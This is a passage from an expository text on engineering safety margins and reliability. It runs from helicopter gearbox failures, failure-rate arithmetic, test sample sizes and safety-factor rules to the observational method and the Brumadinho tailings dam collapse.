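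Airbus estimated that a gear would now break without prior detection about 4 times in a billion flight hours. Accident Investigation Board Norway objected that the estimate drew on experience with an older model, which has nine planet gears and different bearing loads. Without the data from that model, the estimate would be 28 in a billion.

European rules already required large helicopters to carry debris detectors, but until 2021 manufacturers did not have to show how well the detectors worked. The amendment described in EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2021/016/R* (2021) requires them to demonstrate that the detectors are effective. A manufacturer that can't justify another amount of debris for the demonstration may use 60 milligrams. During the consultation, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority recommended that EASA consider whether a detector meeting the proposed rule would have had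 a reasonable chance of preventing the accidents off Scotland and at Turøy.

The British AAIB's *G-VSKP Safety Recommendation Document* notes that by May 2024, guidance on fatigue in large helicopters also called for manufacturers to consider cracks caused by rolling contact. The Norwegian investigators had gone further and recommended a rule that no failure inside a main gearbox may be catastrophic. They doubted that any warning system could be good enough, so they wanted a second path for the load.

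### When age does not predict failure

Many parts have no safe life because their failures have nothing to do with age. If such a part has a constant failure rate λ, its chance of surviving for t hours is e^(−λt). For a part that has already run for s hours, the chance of surviving another t is

e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt)

which is the same as for a new part. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, the chance of failure in the next 1,000 hours is 1 per cent, whether the part is a day old or twenty years old.

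A thousand such parts that run for 10,000 hours each will have about 100 failures. Fitting a fresh set halfway through won't lower that number and may raise it. If 1 new part in 200 is faulty or badly fitted and fails at once, the fresh set adds 5 failures.

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a United Airlines study for the US Defense Department, used the airline's records to check the industry's earlier assumption that most equipment wears out and needs regular overhauls. Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns* reports that 89 per cent of the items never reached an age at which they began to wear out, and only 4 per cent followed the traditional "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate is high at first, then low and steady, and finally rises as parts wear out. The WBDG, an American guide to building design, quotes the study's conclusion that a policy based only on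 a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate".

Some items with no wear-out period fail most often when new, rather than at a constant rate, so replacing them on schedule does more harm than good. The records also cover only the ages that the items reached. If an airline replaces every item at 5,000 hours, its records won't show that an item wears out at 8,000.

AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47* says the finding concerns non-structural aircraft components, so the finding does not contradict the case for retiring a wing at a fixed age. *Rethinking Maintenance*, published in the reliability magazine Reliamag, warns that the 89 per cent figure is misleading when applied to every kind of equipment. A factory with many pumps, belts and seals may have a much larger share of parts that wear out.

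### Lowering the failure rate by derating

Engineers can lower the failure rate of a part that fails at random by running it well below its rated limits, which is called derating. NASA's instructions for electronic parts on spacecraft, EEE-INST-002, limit ordinary ceramic capacitors to 60 per cent of their rated voltage. A capacitor rated at 50 volts may therefore operate at no more than 30 volts, so its rated voltage is at least about 1.7 times the applied voltage.

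The benefit of derating depends on how strongly the failure rate responds to voltage. If we assume, for example, that the rate rises with the cube of the voltage, running a part at 60 per cent of full voltage lowers the rate to 0.6³, or 22 per cent, of its full-voltage value. One failure in 100,000 hours becomes about one in 460,000. If the rate rises with the fifth power, it drops to 8 per cent. For the power transistors that neutrons can destroy, most of the benefit comes from running below their voltage threshold.

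Derating reduces only the failures that depend on the stress being lowered. Suppose a fifth of the capacitor failures come from cracked solder joints, which do not depend on voltage. With the cube law, the total failure rate then falls only to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.22, or about 37 per cent of its original value. Lowering the voltage further cannot take it below 20 per cent.

### Failures that stay hidden

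A backup pump can fail months before anyone needs it. Such a hidden failure does no harm until then, so a test can still find it in time. This is true even if the pump gives no warning before it fails, and so has no P–F interval.

Suppose the pump fails at a constant rate λ and someone tests it every T hours, repairing it at once if it is dead. The chance that it fails between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point between them, so on average the pump stays dead for T/2 hours. The share of time for which it is dead, called its unavailability, is therefore

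λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

as long as λT is small. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours and a test every 2,000 hours, or roughly every 12 weeks, the unavailability is 0.01. If the main pump breaks down once in ten years, there will be no working pump about once in a thousand years.

Testing twice as often halves the unavailability, unless the test takes the pump out of action. If each test takes τ hours, testing adds τ/T to the unavailability. The total, λT/2 + τ/T, is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For a 10-hour test this is about 1,400 hours, which gives an unavailability of 0.014. Testing every 500 hours would raise it to 0.0225, because the extra time under test would exceed the downtime saved by finding failures sooner.

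### Two pumps and one flood

A second backup pump should greatly reduce the chance of having no working backup. If both pumps are tested on the same day, the chance that both are dead at a time t after the test is about (λt)². Averaged over the test interval T, this is (λT)²/3, or about 0.00013. This is slightly higher than the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the pumps' average chances of being dead, 0.01 each, because both pumps are most likely to be dead at the same time, just before the next test. Testing them alternately, 1,000 hours apart, lowers the average chance that both are dead to about 0.00008.

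These figures apply only if the pumps fail independently. The same flood may disable both, or a mechanic may fit the same wrong seal to each. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable every pump, those causes alone give an unavailability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The table adds the remaining, independent failures to this figure.

| Number of backup pumps | Unavailability if failures are independent | Unavailability if a tenth of failures disable every pump |
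|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000002 | 0.0010 |

The second pump makes the system 75 times as dependable if failures are independent, but only 9 times if a tenth of them share a cause. In the latter case, a third pump adds almost nothing. Cutting the share of failures with a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth helps more, lowering the unavailability of two pumps to about 0.0002. Engineers can reduce common causes by putting the pumps in separate rooms, buying them from different makers, or having different people maintain them. Testing the pumps alternately also helps, because a shared failure lasts half as long on average if a mechanic who finds one pump dead immediately checks the other.

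The share of failures that have a common cause is hard to measure. If a pair of pumps fails together once in a thousand years, a single plant will have no useful record of joint failures, though it will soon record many failures of single pumps. An engineer may therefore know λ quite well but still have to guess the common-cause share, which limits the reliability of the system.

When duplicate parts share a load, each should also be strong enough to carry all of it, in case the other breaks. A manufacturer once asked the FAA whether a fuselage fitting made of two back-to-back parts counted as two specimens in a fatigue test. The FAA answered that it did only if either part could bear the fitting's full design load alone, because otherwise the fitting would fail as soon as one part did.

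Having several parts does not protect a system that needs all of them. The gearbox at Turøy had eight planet gears, but any one of them could jam the rest, so each gear added a way for the gearbox to fail.

The monitoring on that helicopter was also vulnerable to a common-cause failure. Mechanics checked the magnetic plugs and the oil filter separately, but both checks depended on the gear shedding enough metal and the oil carrying it to them. More plugs of the same kind might have caught a few more flakes, but they could not have detected a crack that released hardly any.

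## Setting a margin when test data are scarce

Engineers estimate a Weibull modulus, a scatter factor or a failure rate from items that have broken. The maker of a new component may have only a few test results, perhaps with no failures among them. The maker then has to work out how much it can conclude from those results, and rely on assumptions or judgement for the rest.

### What a run of successes proves

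If every item has the same chance R of passing a test, independently of the others, the chance that n items all pass is Rⁿ. If R is 0.90, ten items all pass 35 per cent of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence that reliability exceeds 0.90. Twenty-nine items would all pass less than 5 per cent of the time, so after 29 successes without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that reliability is at least 0.90.

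To demonstrate a reliability R with confidence C, the engineer needs a run so long that items with a reliability of only R would complete it with a probability of 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

rounded up to a whole number.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Tests at 90% confidence | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
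| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the number of tests required, but cutting the permitted chance of failure tenfold takes about ten times as many.

The formula leads to a shortcut called the rule of three. When the chance of failure p is small, ln R is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is therefore about 3/n. After 100 successes, the bound is about 3 per cent. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000, a typical yearly target for a structure, would take about 300,000 successes.

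The formula allows no failures. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 93 items instead of 59 to show 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. The formula also assumes that the tested items and the test conditions represent those in service. Tests on 59 brackets cut from one steel plate give much weaker evidence about next year's deliveries than about that plate.

Engineers can run fewer tests if they load the items above the service stress, but they must then assume how strength varies. Under the Weibull formula, multiplying the stress by k multiplies the number of critical flaws by k^m, so one survival at the higher stress counts as k^m survivals at the service stress. With a modulus m of 10 and a test stress 1.5 times the service stress, 52 survivals are enough to demonstrate 99.9 per cent reliability, instead of 2,995. If the true m is 7, the same 52 survivals only show that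 the chance of failure is below about 1 in 300, not 1 in 1,000.

### Tolerance bounds for aircraft metals

A pass-or-fail test does not measure how close each specimen came to breaking. If testers load every specimen until it breaks, they can calculate a tolerance bound, a strength that at least a stated share of the material will exceed, with a stated confidence. Rubadue (2015), in *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties*, defines the two bounds used in MMPDS, the main American handbook of metal properties for aircraft. At least 90 per cent of the material should reach the B-basis value, with 95 per cent confidence. For the A-basis value the share is 99 per cent, but if the metal's specification guarantees only a lower strength, the handbook uses that strength instead.

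The choice between them depends on what happens if the part breaks. The American rule for airliners, *Material strength properties and material design values* (eCFR, 1964), requires the 99 per cent level where a single member carries the load and its failure would make the component lose its structural integrity. It accepts 90 per cent where other members would safely take over the load. Designers may also use higher design values if someone tests a specimen of each item before use, so checking every item can again replace some of the margin for scatter.

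The simplest tolerance bound is the weakest result in a large sample. The true A-level is the strength that 99 per cent of the material exceeds. The weakest of n specimens is stronger than this level only if all n are, and the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. This is the failure-free formula again, and Rubadue gives the same number of specimens for an A-basis value that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. By the same arithmetic, a B-basis value requires 29 specimens.

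Assuming a distribution reduces the number of specimens needed. If strengths follow a bell curve, the lower bound on strength is the sample average minus k standard deviations, where k is larger for small samples because their average and standard deviation are less certain. The next table is for an imaginary alloy with a sample average of 500 MPa and a sample standard deviation of 20 MPa.

| Number of specimens | B-basis value (MPa) | A-basis value (MPa) |
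|---|---|---|
| 10 | 453 | 420 |
| 30 | 464 | 439 |
| 100 | 469 | 446 |
| Unlimited | 474 | 453 |

With ten specimens, the designer loses 33 MPa of usable strength only because too little is known about the metal. Testing twenty more specimens recovers more than half of that loss.

Rubadue cautions that the strength of metals does not follow a bell curve. To judge how lopsided the distribution is, MMPDS specifies at least 100 specimens, from ten lots and ten heats (separate melts of the metal). Strength often differs noticeably between producers, so a hundred specimens from one mill could give a precise estimate that is wrong for metal from another mill.

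### Dividing the margin by its uncertainty

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, notes that the country had carried out about 1,000 tests by then but had designed only a few to measure the uncertainties in a particular part of the explosive package. The weapons laboratories still have to assess every year whether the weapons would work, and in 2001 they began developing a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

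The method divides a weapon's operation into critical steps, each with a threshold that some quantity has to exceed. The *Overview* chapter of a 2009 National Research Council review gives a detonator as an example. The detonator needs 100 volts to fire, and this varies by up to 5 volts between detonators. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin M is 150 − 100 = 50 volts, the total uncertainty U is 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and the ratio M/U is about 3.3.

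When the ratio is above 1, even the lowest credible supply (here 140 volts) exceeds the highest credible threshold (105 volts). But U is also an estimate, so the laboratories want a ratio well above 1. According to GAO, the laboratories' 2003 white paper required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" but did not define the word. There was therefore no fixed pass mark. According to the Council, a ratio far above 1 should give high confidence, and one not significantly above 1 calls for careful examination.

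The factor of safety for the detonator is 150 ÷ 100, or 1.5, and only a change to the hardware can raise it. But better measurements can raise M/U. Reducing the uncertainty from 15 volts to 10 raises M/U from 3.3 to 5 with the same detonator and supply. Managers can use M/U to decide whether to spend money on a larger margin or on reducing the uncertainty.

The review endorsed QMU as sound and valuable, but its second chapter, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, lists serious problems. The laboratories had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. Suppose the firing system supplied only 122.5 volts, which makes M/U equal to 1.5. The detonator then fails about 1 time in 45 if 10 and 5 volts are each one standard deviation of a bell curve, but about 1 time in 35,000 if they are each two.

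The laboratories preferred to treat U as an outer limit that covers essentially every possibility. Critics replied that the distributions may have long tails, in which case no such limit exists. Even if one does exist, it may be difficult to show that an estimate of U reaches it.

Most of the thresholds in a weapon, unlike the detonator's, come from computer simulations. The programs left out some of the physics or represented it crudely, and scientists adjusted four parameters to make the results match old explosions. Few of those explosions were near a threshold, so data were scarcest where the margin depended on them most. The National Research Council also found no clear way to estimate how wrong a simulation that matches past tests will be about an untested device. That estimate relies heavily on expert judgement. *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, the review's summary, accepted that a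 new warhead could in principle be certified without a nuclear test if its design was close enough to tested ones, and advised the laboratories to look for ways to quantify "closeness".

Two devices can also have the same calculated reliability but different kinds of uncertainty. The Council imagines two devices, each with a calculated 90 per cent chance of working. The first comes from a loose manufacturing process, and one item in ten is bad. The second comes from a very uniform process, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its designers have misjudged a property of the material, in which case every item fails. If two items are used, the chance that at least one works rises to 99 per cent for the first device but stays at 90 per cent for the second, because the designers' error would be a common cause of failure.

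### Keeping away from a cliff edge

The laboratories plot these margins on what they call a cliff chart, which shows performance dropping abruptly once the voltage, or another measured quantity, falls below its threshold. Nuclear power plants have similar cliff edges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the standard for their design in *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*. IAEA (2016), a guide to applying the standard, explains that the agency revised it in light of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where a tsunami flooded the backup power supply and the reactors lost their cooling.

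Designers must provide enough margin to avoid cliff-edge effects, according to a summary of the requirement in training slides from Tokai University (2025). For equipment that is the last protection against a large or early release of radioactive material, the margin must also cover hazards more severe than those selected for the design. The agency strengthened its safety assessment rules in the same way, according to companion Tokai slides.

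If a plant's engineers expect a highest flood of 5 metres and put all the emergency generators 6 metres above sea level, a flood of 5.9 metres does no harm, but one of 6.1 metres disables every generator. Whether a 1-metre margin is adequate depends on how well the engineers know the highest flood. For the same 6-to-5 ratio, the chance that the true figure exceeds 6 metres is about 1 in 44 if their estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and about 1 in 6 if the standard deviation is 1 metre.

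Moving all the generators up to 8 metres raises the flood level at which the plant would lose them all at once. If the engineers instead leave one at 6 metres and put another at 8, with separate cables and switchgear, a flood slightly above 6 metres disables only one of them. The plant then loses its generators more gradually as the water rises, which helps when nobody trusts the flood estimate.

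Because "adequate" is not quantified, designers and regulators have to set the distance case by case. The requirement may change, since the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) proposes a full revision of the standard.

### Choosing a factor by judgement

A designer of an ordinary machine part may not have a hundred specimens to test, a simulation or a design code to follow. Lecture slides from the University of Florida recommend a factor of 1.25 to 2.0 for ductile structures under steady loads when the designer has high confidence in all the design data, and larger factors as confidence falls. Other methods break this judgement into parts.

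In the 1960s, Alfred Pugsley, a British structural engineer, developed a method for choosing a factor of safety. In the version that machine-design textbooks reproduce, the designer rates three things from very good to poor: the materials and workmanship (including maintenance and inspection), the control over the load, and the accuracy of the stress analysis. A table converts the three ratings into a number between 1.1 and 3.95. A second table gives a multiplier between 1.0 and 1.6, based on the danger to people and the economic loss if the part fails. The designer multiplies the two numbers to get the factor of safety, which can range from 1.1 to about 6.3.

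Robert Norton's textbook *Machine Design* (Pearson, 2021) has a section on choosing a safety factor. Norton's rule uses three ratings:

| Rating | Data on the material | Conditions in service | Calculation of load and stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Tests on the actual material | Same as in the tests | Checked against experiments |
| 2 | Representative | Ordinary room conditions | Accurate |
| 3 | Fairly representative | Moderately harsh | Approximate |
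| 5 or more | Poorly representative | Extremely harsh | Crude |

The factor of safety is the highest of the three ratings for a ductile material and twice the highest for a brittle one. Norton doubles it for brittle materials because designers measure the margin of a brittle part from the stress at which it breaks. They measure the margin of a ductile part from the stress at which it yields, and a part that yields under a steady load usually gives some visible warning before it breaks.

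Suppose a cast-iron tie bar holds a steady pull of 20 kN outdoors. The foundry's data are representative of the iron (2), the weather is moderately harsh (3), and the stress in a straight bar is easy to calculate accurately (2). The highest rating, 3, is doubled because cast iron is brittle, giving a safety factor of 6. If the iron breaks at 200 MPa, the permitted stress is 200 ÷ 6, or about 33 MPa, and the bar needs a cross-section of 600 mm². A bar of ductile steel that yields at 250 MPa would have a factor of 3 and need only 240 mm².

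Because only the highest rating counts, laboratory tests of the actual iron would not change the factor. If the designer tested the iron after long exposure to the same weather, both the first and second ratings would fall to 1.3. The highest rating would then be the 2 for the stress calculation, and the factor would fall to 4. The rule thus directs effort to whatever the designer knows least about. Its weakness is that a part with three ratings of 3 gets the same factor as a part with only one rating of 3 and two lower ratings.

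For this bar, Pugsley's tables give a factor of 2.05 × 1.3, or about 2.7, assuming fair materials and maintenance, good control of the load, a good analysis and serious consequences of both kinds. That is less than half of Norton's 6. Nearly all of the difference comes from Norton's doubling for brittleness, which Pugsley's tables don't account for.

Neither method gives a probability of failure. If 200 MPa is the median strength of bars this size and their strengths follow a Weibull distribution, a factor of 6 means a failure probability of about 1 in 87 million when m is 10, and 1 in 11,000 when m is 5. A designer who has only the three ratings can't tell which figure is closer to correct.

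### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Some engineers think this is reason enough to give up factors of safety. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper in the library of the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that because strength and load both vary, their ratio also varies, and a single value gives only the middle of its distribution. The paper concludes that the probability of failure should replace the conventional concept of safety, or at least serve as its only rational measure. The steel and glass rods illustrate the problem, since both have a factor of 2 but their chances of breaking are very different. Modern codes keep factors but derive them from targets for β.

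Probabilities, unlike safety factors, also let an owner with money for one repair work out whether a stronger beam or a second pump would prevent more deaths. People can also check a probability against experience, at least in principle. If an engineer gives each of 1,000 window panes a 1 per cent chance of breaking under a certain load, about ten should break under that load. An engineer whose estimates pass such checks is well calibrated. There is no comparable check on whether 3 was the right safety factor for a particular bar.

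The check works only for fairly common failures. For a yearly failure chance of 1 in 100,000, it would take 300,000 structure-years without a collapse, all from structures similar enough to count together. A new kind of component has no such record, and its calculated failure probability depends on an unobserved tail, as it does for ceramics.

Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, compare engineering with toxicology, where regulators commonly divide the highest dose that did animals no harm by 100. They distinguish variability, such as the scatter between specimens, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Testing more specimens measures the scatter better, but it doesn't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to include in the test. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, argues that engineers design for safety partly to cope with events that can't be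 given a meaningful probability.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures. But they argue that most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to yield an objective probability of failure, so safety factors remain indispensable against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

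A defender of probabilities can argue that ignorance should have a probability too. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that the Bayesian approach, which treats probability as a degree of belief, should in principle be able to cover every uncertainty, though he acknowledges that practitioners still add other safeguards. Suppose a calculation gives a failure chance of one in a million, but the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has missed something important. If the part would then fail 1 time in 10, the total chance of failure is about 1 in 10,000. If the engineer instead puts the chance of an omission at 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 1,000. The result depends almost entirely on the engineer's estimate, and no test data support either figure. The engineer is still relying on judgement, but the calculation shows how much that judgement affects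 the result.

Engineers can set a factor of safety without such a figure. With a factor of 3, a part can lose almost two-thirds of its strength and still carry its load, whether the cause is corrosion, a bad weld or an unexpected chemical. This supports Doorn and Hansson's position, but only for causes that weaken the part or add to its load. A stronger deck, for example, would not necessarily have stopped the Tacoma Narrows bridge from twisting in the wind.

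Their argument also does not settle how large the factor should be. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, by Clausen and Cantwell, describes such rules as methods for reaching a decision from incomplete data, not as criteria for whether the decision is right. People use them partly because they are simple and partly because a decision often can't wait for better data. Decades of good results with one kind of part support using the same factor for that kind of part, but a designer who applies it to a new kind is assuming that the unknown hazards are no worse.

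## When monitoring may stand in for margin, and when it may not

Engineers who build in the ground seldom know its strength well, because a few boreholes have to represent a whole site. They can choose a factor of safety large enough for the worst ground that might be there. Or they can design for the ground they think most likely, measure how it behaves during construction, and strengthen the works if the measurements are bad. The second approach is cheaper and is called the observational method. The American engineer Ralph Peck set out its rules in a lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969). According to ICE's *What is the observational method?*, Peck argued that site investigations took great effort and still gave an incomplete picture of the ground.

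### Designing for the likely ground

*The Observational Method*, a 2026 conference paper by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, reproduces Peck's eight steps. The engineer explores the site, works out the most probable conditions and the worst conceivable ones, and designs for the probable ones. The engineer then chooses what to measure, calculates the readings to expect under both sets of conditions, and decides beforehand what to do about every foreseeable deviation. During construction, the crew takes the measurements and changes the design if necessary.

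Suppose a wall around a deep excavation costs €10 million if designed for the worst ground and €8 million if designed for the likely ground. There is a 10 per cent chance that the ground is bad, in which case strengthening the cheaper wall costs another €4 million. The cheaper design then costs €8.4 million on average. But if the crew notices the problem too late in one out of ten cases of bad ground, and a collapse costs €200 million, the average rises to €10.4 million. The cheaper design is worth choosing only if the crew misses fewer than about 8 per cent of bad cases, and counting deaths would lower that limit.

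The crew also needs to know when to act. Suppose the wall can safely move 40 mm, bad ground moves it 2 mm a day, and new props take a week to order and fit. The wall will move 14 mm during that week, so the crew has to act by the time it has moved 26 mm. This is the same subtraction as for the pump bearing, with distance instead of time. If the wall would snap after moving 3 mm, no trigger level would work, because it would fail before the props were fitted.

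O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow the method only where the ground and structure are "not prone to sudden or progressive collapse". Eurocode 7, the European code for foundations and earthworks, was the first code to permit the method explicitly. It requires instruments and analysis fast enough to keep up with possible changes in conditions.

Peck's contribution to *Past and Future of Applied Soil Mechanics*, a discussion of a 1961 paper by Karl Terzaghi, compares two nearby grain elevators with similar loads on almost identical soil. After about 20 years, one began to shift sideways. Its movement doubled roughly every five years and passed a foot, so the owners gave it more support before it failed. The other had no visible movement, and people considered it more stable, but after some minor incidents it collapsed within a day or two.

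The second elevator had a few sloping timber piles under it, which were stiff enough to keep it from moving but too weak to hold it indefinitely. When one or a few of them broke, the soil could not take over the load quickly enough. Peck admitted that, if asked beforehand, he would quite possibly have recommended taking precise measurements and making repairs only if the movement accelerated, and the elevator would still have collapsed. A rough calculation of the load on the sloping piles would have shown the danger.

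### How solid mine waste turns to liquid

Tailings are the fine waste left after a mine has extracted its ore, and mines usually store them wet behind a dam. In the cheapest common design, called upstream construction, each new section of the dam stands partly on tailings deposited earlier. The waste then has to help hold up the dam, although it can lose most of its strength in seconds. Engineers call this static liquefaction, or flow liquefaction, and it doesn't need an earthquake. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, explain how it happens:

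1. Loosely packed grains press against each other, and friction where they touch gives the material its strength. Water fills the gaps.
2. A small disturbance makes some grains slide, and the loose structure starts to collapse into a smaller volume.
3. The water can't escape fast enough, so part of the weight passes from the grains to the water, whose pressure jumps.
4. The grains press together less hard, friction drops, and they can almost float.
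5. If this happens in a large enough volume, the slope gives way under its own weight.

Leaving out any bonding between the grains, the strength of the material is

τ = (σ − u) × tan φ

where σ is the pressure from the weight above, u is the water pressure and φ is the angle of friction. Take tailings that weigh 26 kilonewtons per cubic metre, like those at the Brazilian mine that the panel investigated. At a depth of 20 metres σ is 520 kilopascals (kPa). If the water surface is 5 metres down, u is about 150 kPa, which leaves 370 kPa pressing the grains together. With an assumed tan φ of 0.6, the strength is 222 kPa.

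That is the drained strength, which applies when loads change slowly and water has time to escape. *Nonlinear Viscoplastic Modeling of the Feijão Dam 1 Failure* (2025) puts the peak undrained strength of the mine's fine tailings, for quick changes, at only 0.21 times the pressure between the grains. Once disturbed, they keep about a quarter of that. If the slope exerts an assumed shear stress of 70 kPa at this depth, one spot in the dam has three factors of safety:

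| Condition of the tailings | Strength (kPa) | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Drained | 222 | 3.2 |
| Undrained, before the grains collapse | 78 | 1.1 |
| Undrained, after the grains collapse | 19 | 0.3 |

(A real calculation adds up strength and stress along the whole surface on which the slope might slide.) While everything changes slowly, the tailings seem to have strength to spare and are unlikely to move much. A quick disturbance that uses up the 10 per cent margin in the second row leads directly to the third.

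### Brumadinho

Dam I at the Córrego do Feijão iron mine, near Brumadinho, Brazil, was 86 metres high. The mining company Vale had stopped adding tailings in 2016. At 12:28 on 25 January 2019 the crest dropped, the face bulged, and the slope collapsed completely in less than 10 seconds. About 9.7 million cubic metres of material, three-quarters of what the dam held, flowed out within five minutes and buried the mine's canteen and offices. The disaster killed 272 people, according to the case history *Feijão Dam B-1 (Brazil, 2019)*.

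The dam had 113 water-pressure gauges, 14 survey markers, six inclinometers to measure internal movement and 50 points where staff monitored seepage (Herza and Singh, 2022, *Considerations for Brittleness in Tailings*). A ground-based radar also monitored its face. Robertson and colleagues, the panel Vale had commissioned, found that none of these methods had detected significant movement or change. A drone had filmed the dam a week before it failed, and the panel saw "no apparent signs of distress" in the video.

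Some instruments could not have caught a fast change. Staff read most of the pressure gauges about once a month until late 2018, and about half of them began recording every five minutes only 15 days before the collapse. Four of the six inclinometers had been read just once, so they couldn't show any movement. But the panel thought the tailings themselves accounted for the lack of warning. Iron oxide had bonded the grains, which made the material stiff as well as brittle, like the sloping piles under Peck's elevator.

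A nearby seismograph recorded faint vibrations starting 28 seconds before the first visible movement, which is too little time to evacuate a canteen. It had also recorded vibrations of similar size in June 2018, during problems installing a drain, and the dam had stood for another seven months.

Claims Journal (2019) reported that critics said there had been ample warning. Brazil's mining agency accused Vale of withholding information that could have prevented the disaster, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*. The panel did not examine corporate responsibility, and its finding does not refute the critics, because there can be signs that a dam is weak without signs that it is about to fail. Water had seeped from the dam's face at times since the fourth raising, in 1995. The designers of that raising calculated factors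 of safety below what they considered ideal, and those of the sixth calculated factors below the required level. These were reasons to strengthen the dam or move the canteen years earlier, whatever the instruments showed in January 2019.

Experts still disagree about what triggered the collapse. Robertson and colleagues blamed slow internal creep combined with heavy rain, and ruled out the drilling in progress that day. A second inquiry, by the Spanish research centre CIMNE, ruled out creep and rain and considered the drilling a possible trigger. The 2025 modelling paper found that a modest wetting, the drilling or both could have been enough. Smart Water Magazine's *Brumadinho dam collapse danger emerged after decommissioning study reveals* describes a study from ETH Zurich in which creep alone was enough to extend a slip surface inside the dam, without outward movement that monitoring could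 have recognised as alarming. Gens, Mánica and colleagues published a reply arguing that this conclusion is not valid. Since experts can't agree on the trigger even after the collapse, a designer can hardly set a margin by predicting it.

### Forty days' notice, found afterwards

Two years after the collapse, *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors* (Grebby, Sowter and colleagues, 2021) challenged the view that the dam had given no warning. The panel's satellite analysis had found slow movement consistent with ordinary settlement, which normally slows with time. Grebby and colleagues used radar images from two satellite tracks, each repeated every 12 days, and a method that can measure ground covered in vegetation. They found that the movement of parts of the dam and the tailings sped up from late October 2018, as rain increased.

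They then estimated the date of collapse with the inverse velocity method, a special case (p = 1) of the forecasting formula that Vasseur's team applied to cracking glass. If movement accelerates in this way, 1 divided by its speed falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the moment of failure. Suppose speeds measured 12 days apart are 0.1, 0.125, 0.167 and 0.25 mm a day. Their inverses are 10, 8, 6 and 4, falling by 2 each time, so the predicted failure is 24 days after the last measurement.

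The predicted period included the actual collapse date at all four places where the ground movement had sped up. Grebby and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when three forecasts overlap. They say this would have happened 44 days before the collapse and given 40 days' notice. The University of Nottingham's *Brazilian dam collapse could have been predicted with latest satellite radar imaging* quotes Grebby as saying routine monitoring could have predicted the date to within a week.

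It is much less clear that an operator could have used the signal at the time. The movements were tiny, at most about 18 mm over 17 months, and Grebby and colleagues give 2 mm as a typical accuracy. In the example above, the ground moves 3 mm in the last 12 days. If the satellite measures 2 mm instead, the best straight line puts the failure 46 days away rather than 24. (The team smoothed the speeds to reduce such errors.)

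The forecasts were also unstable. At one location a correct forecast was possible 75 days before the collapse, but it failed when later images were added. At another, the forecast was correct 44 days ahead, wrong after the next image, and reliable only in the last 20 days. A third location sped up between the last two images, the later one taken three days before the collapse. The forecast was steady only at the fourth location, from 51 days ahead.

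Grebby and colleagues knew the date of the collapse when they chose their method. For the final forecasts they used the run of four or five points that best fitted a straight line, and dropped one point they judged to be faulty. They examined one other dam, at the Gongo Soco mine, where people had already left as a precaution, and found only uniform settlement. One dam is little evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm. Five of the seven researchers were affiliated with a company whose software they used, and a patent on the method was pending.

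The rate of false alarms matters because collapses are rare. Suppose operators monitor 1,000 dams and one fails each year. If the method flags every dam that fails, but also 1 in 20 sound dams each year, there would be about 50 false alarms for each real one, and an alarm would mean about a 2 per cent chance of collapse. That is easily high enough to justify closing a canteen below the dam and taking a closer look, which is roughly how Grebby and colleagues propose using the method. Keeping a town empty for months on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

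The American Geophysical Union's landslide blog (AGU, 2021) described the study as welcome evidence that even dams that fail very rapidly probably show signs beforehand, and cited other research finding that even a short warning would have saved many lives. A warning may not be enough to save the dam, however. In the University of Pretoria thesis *Centrifuge and Numerical Modelling of Triggers of Slope Failures*, Crous (2025) built small slopes of sand and found that the toe was especially sensitive when nearly saturated. Adding a supporting bank there could itself set off the collapse. At Brumadinho, Vale had stopped installing deep drains after the fifteenth caused muddy water to flow from the dam. Forty days' notice would therefore have helped to move people away, but the observational method also requires a safe way to strengthen the structure, and it is doubtful that one existed by then.

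### Conservative criteria and their cost

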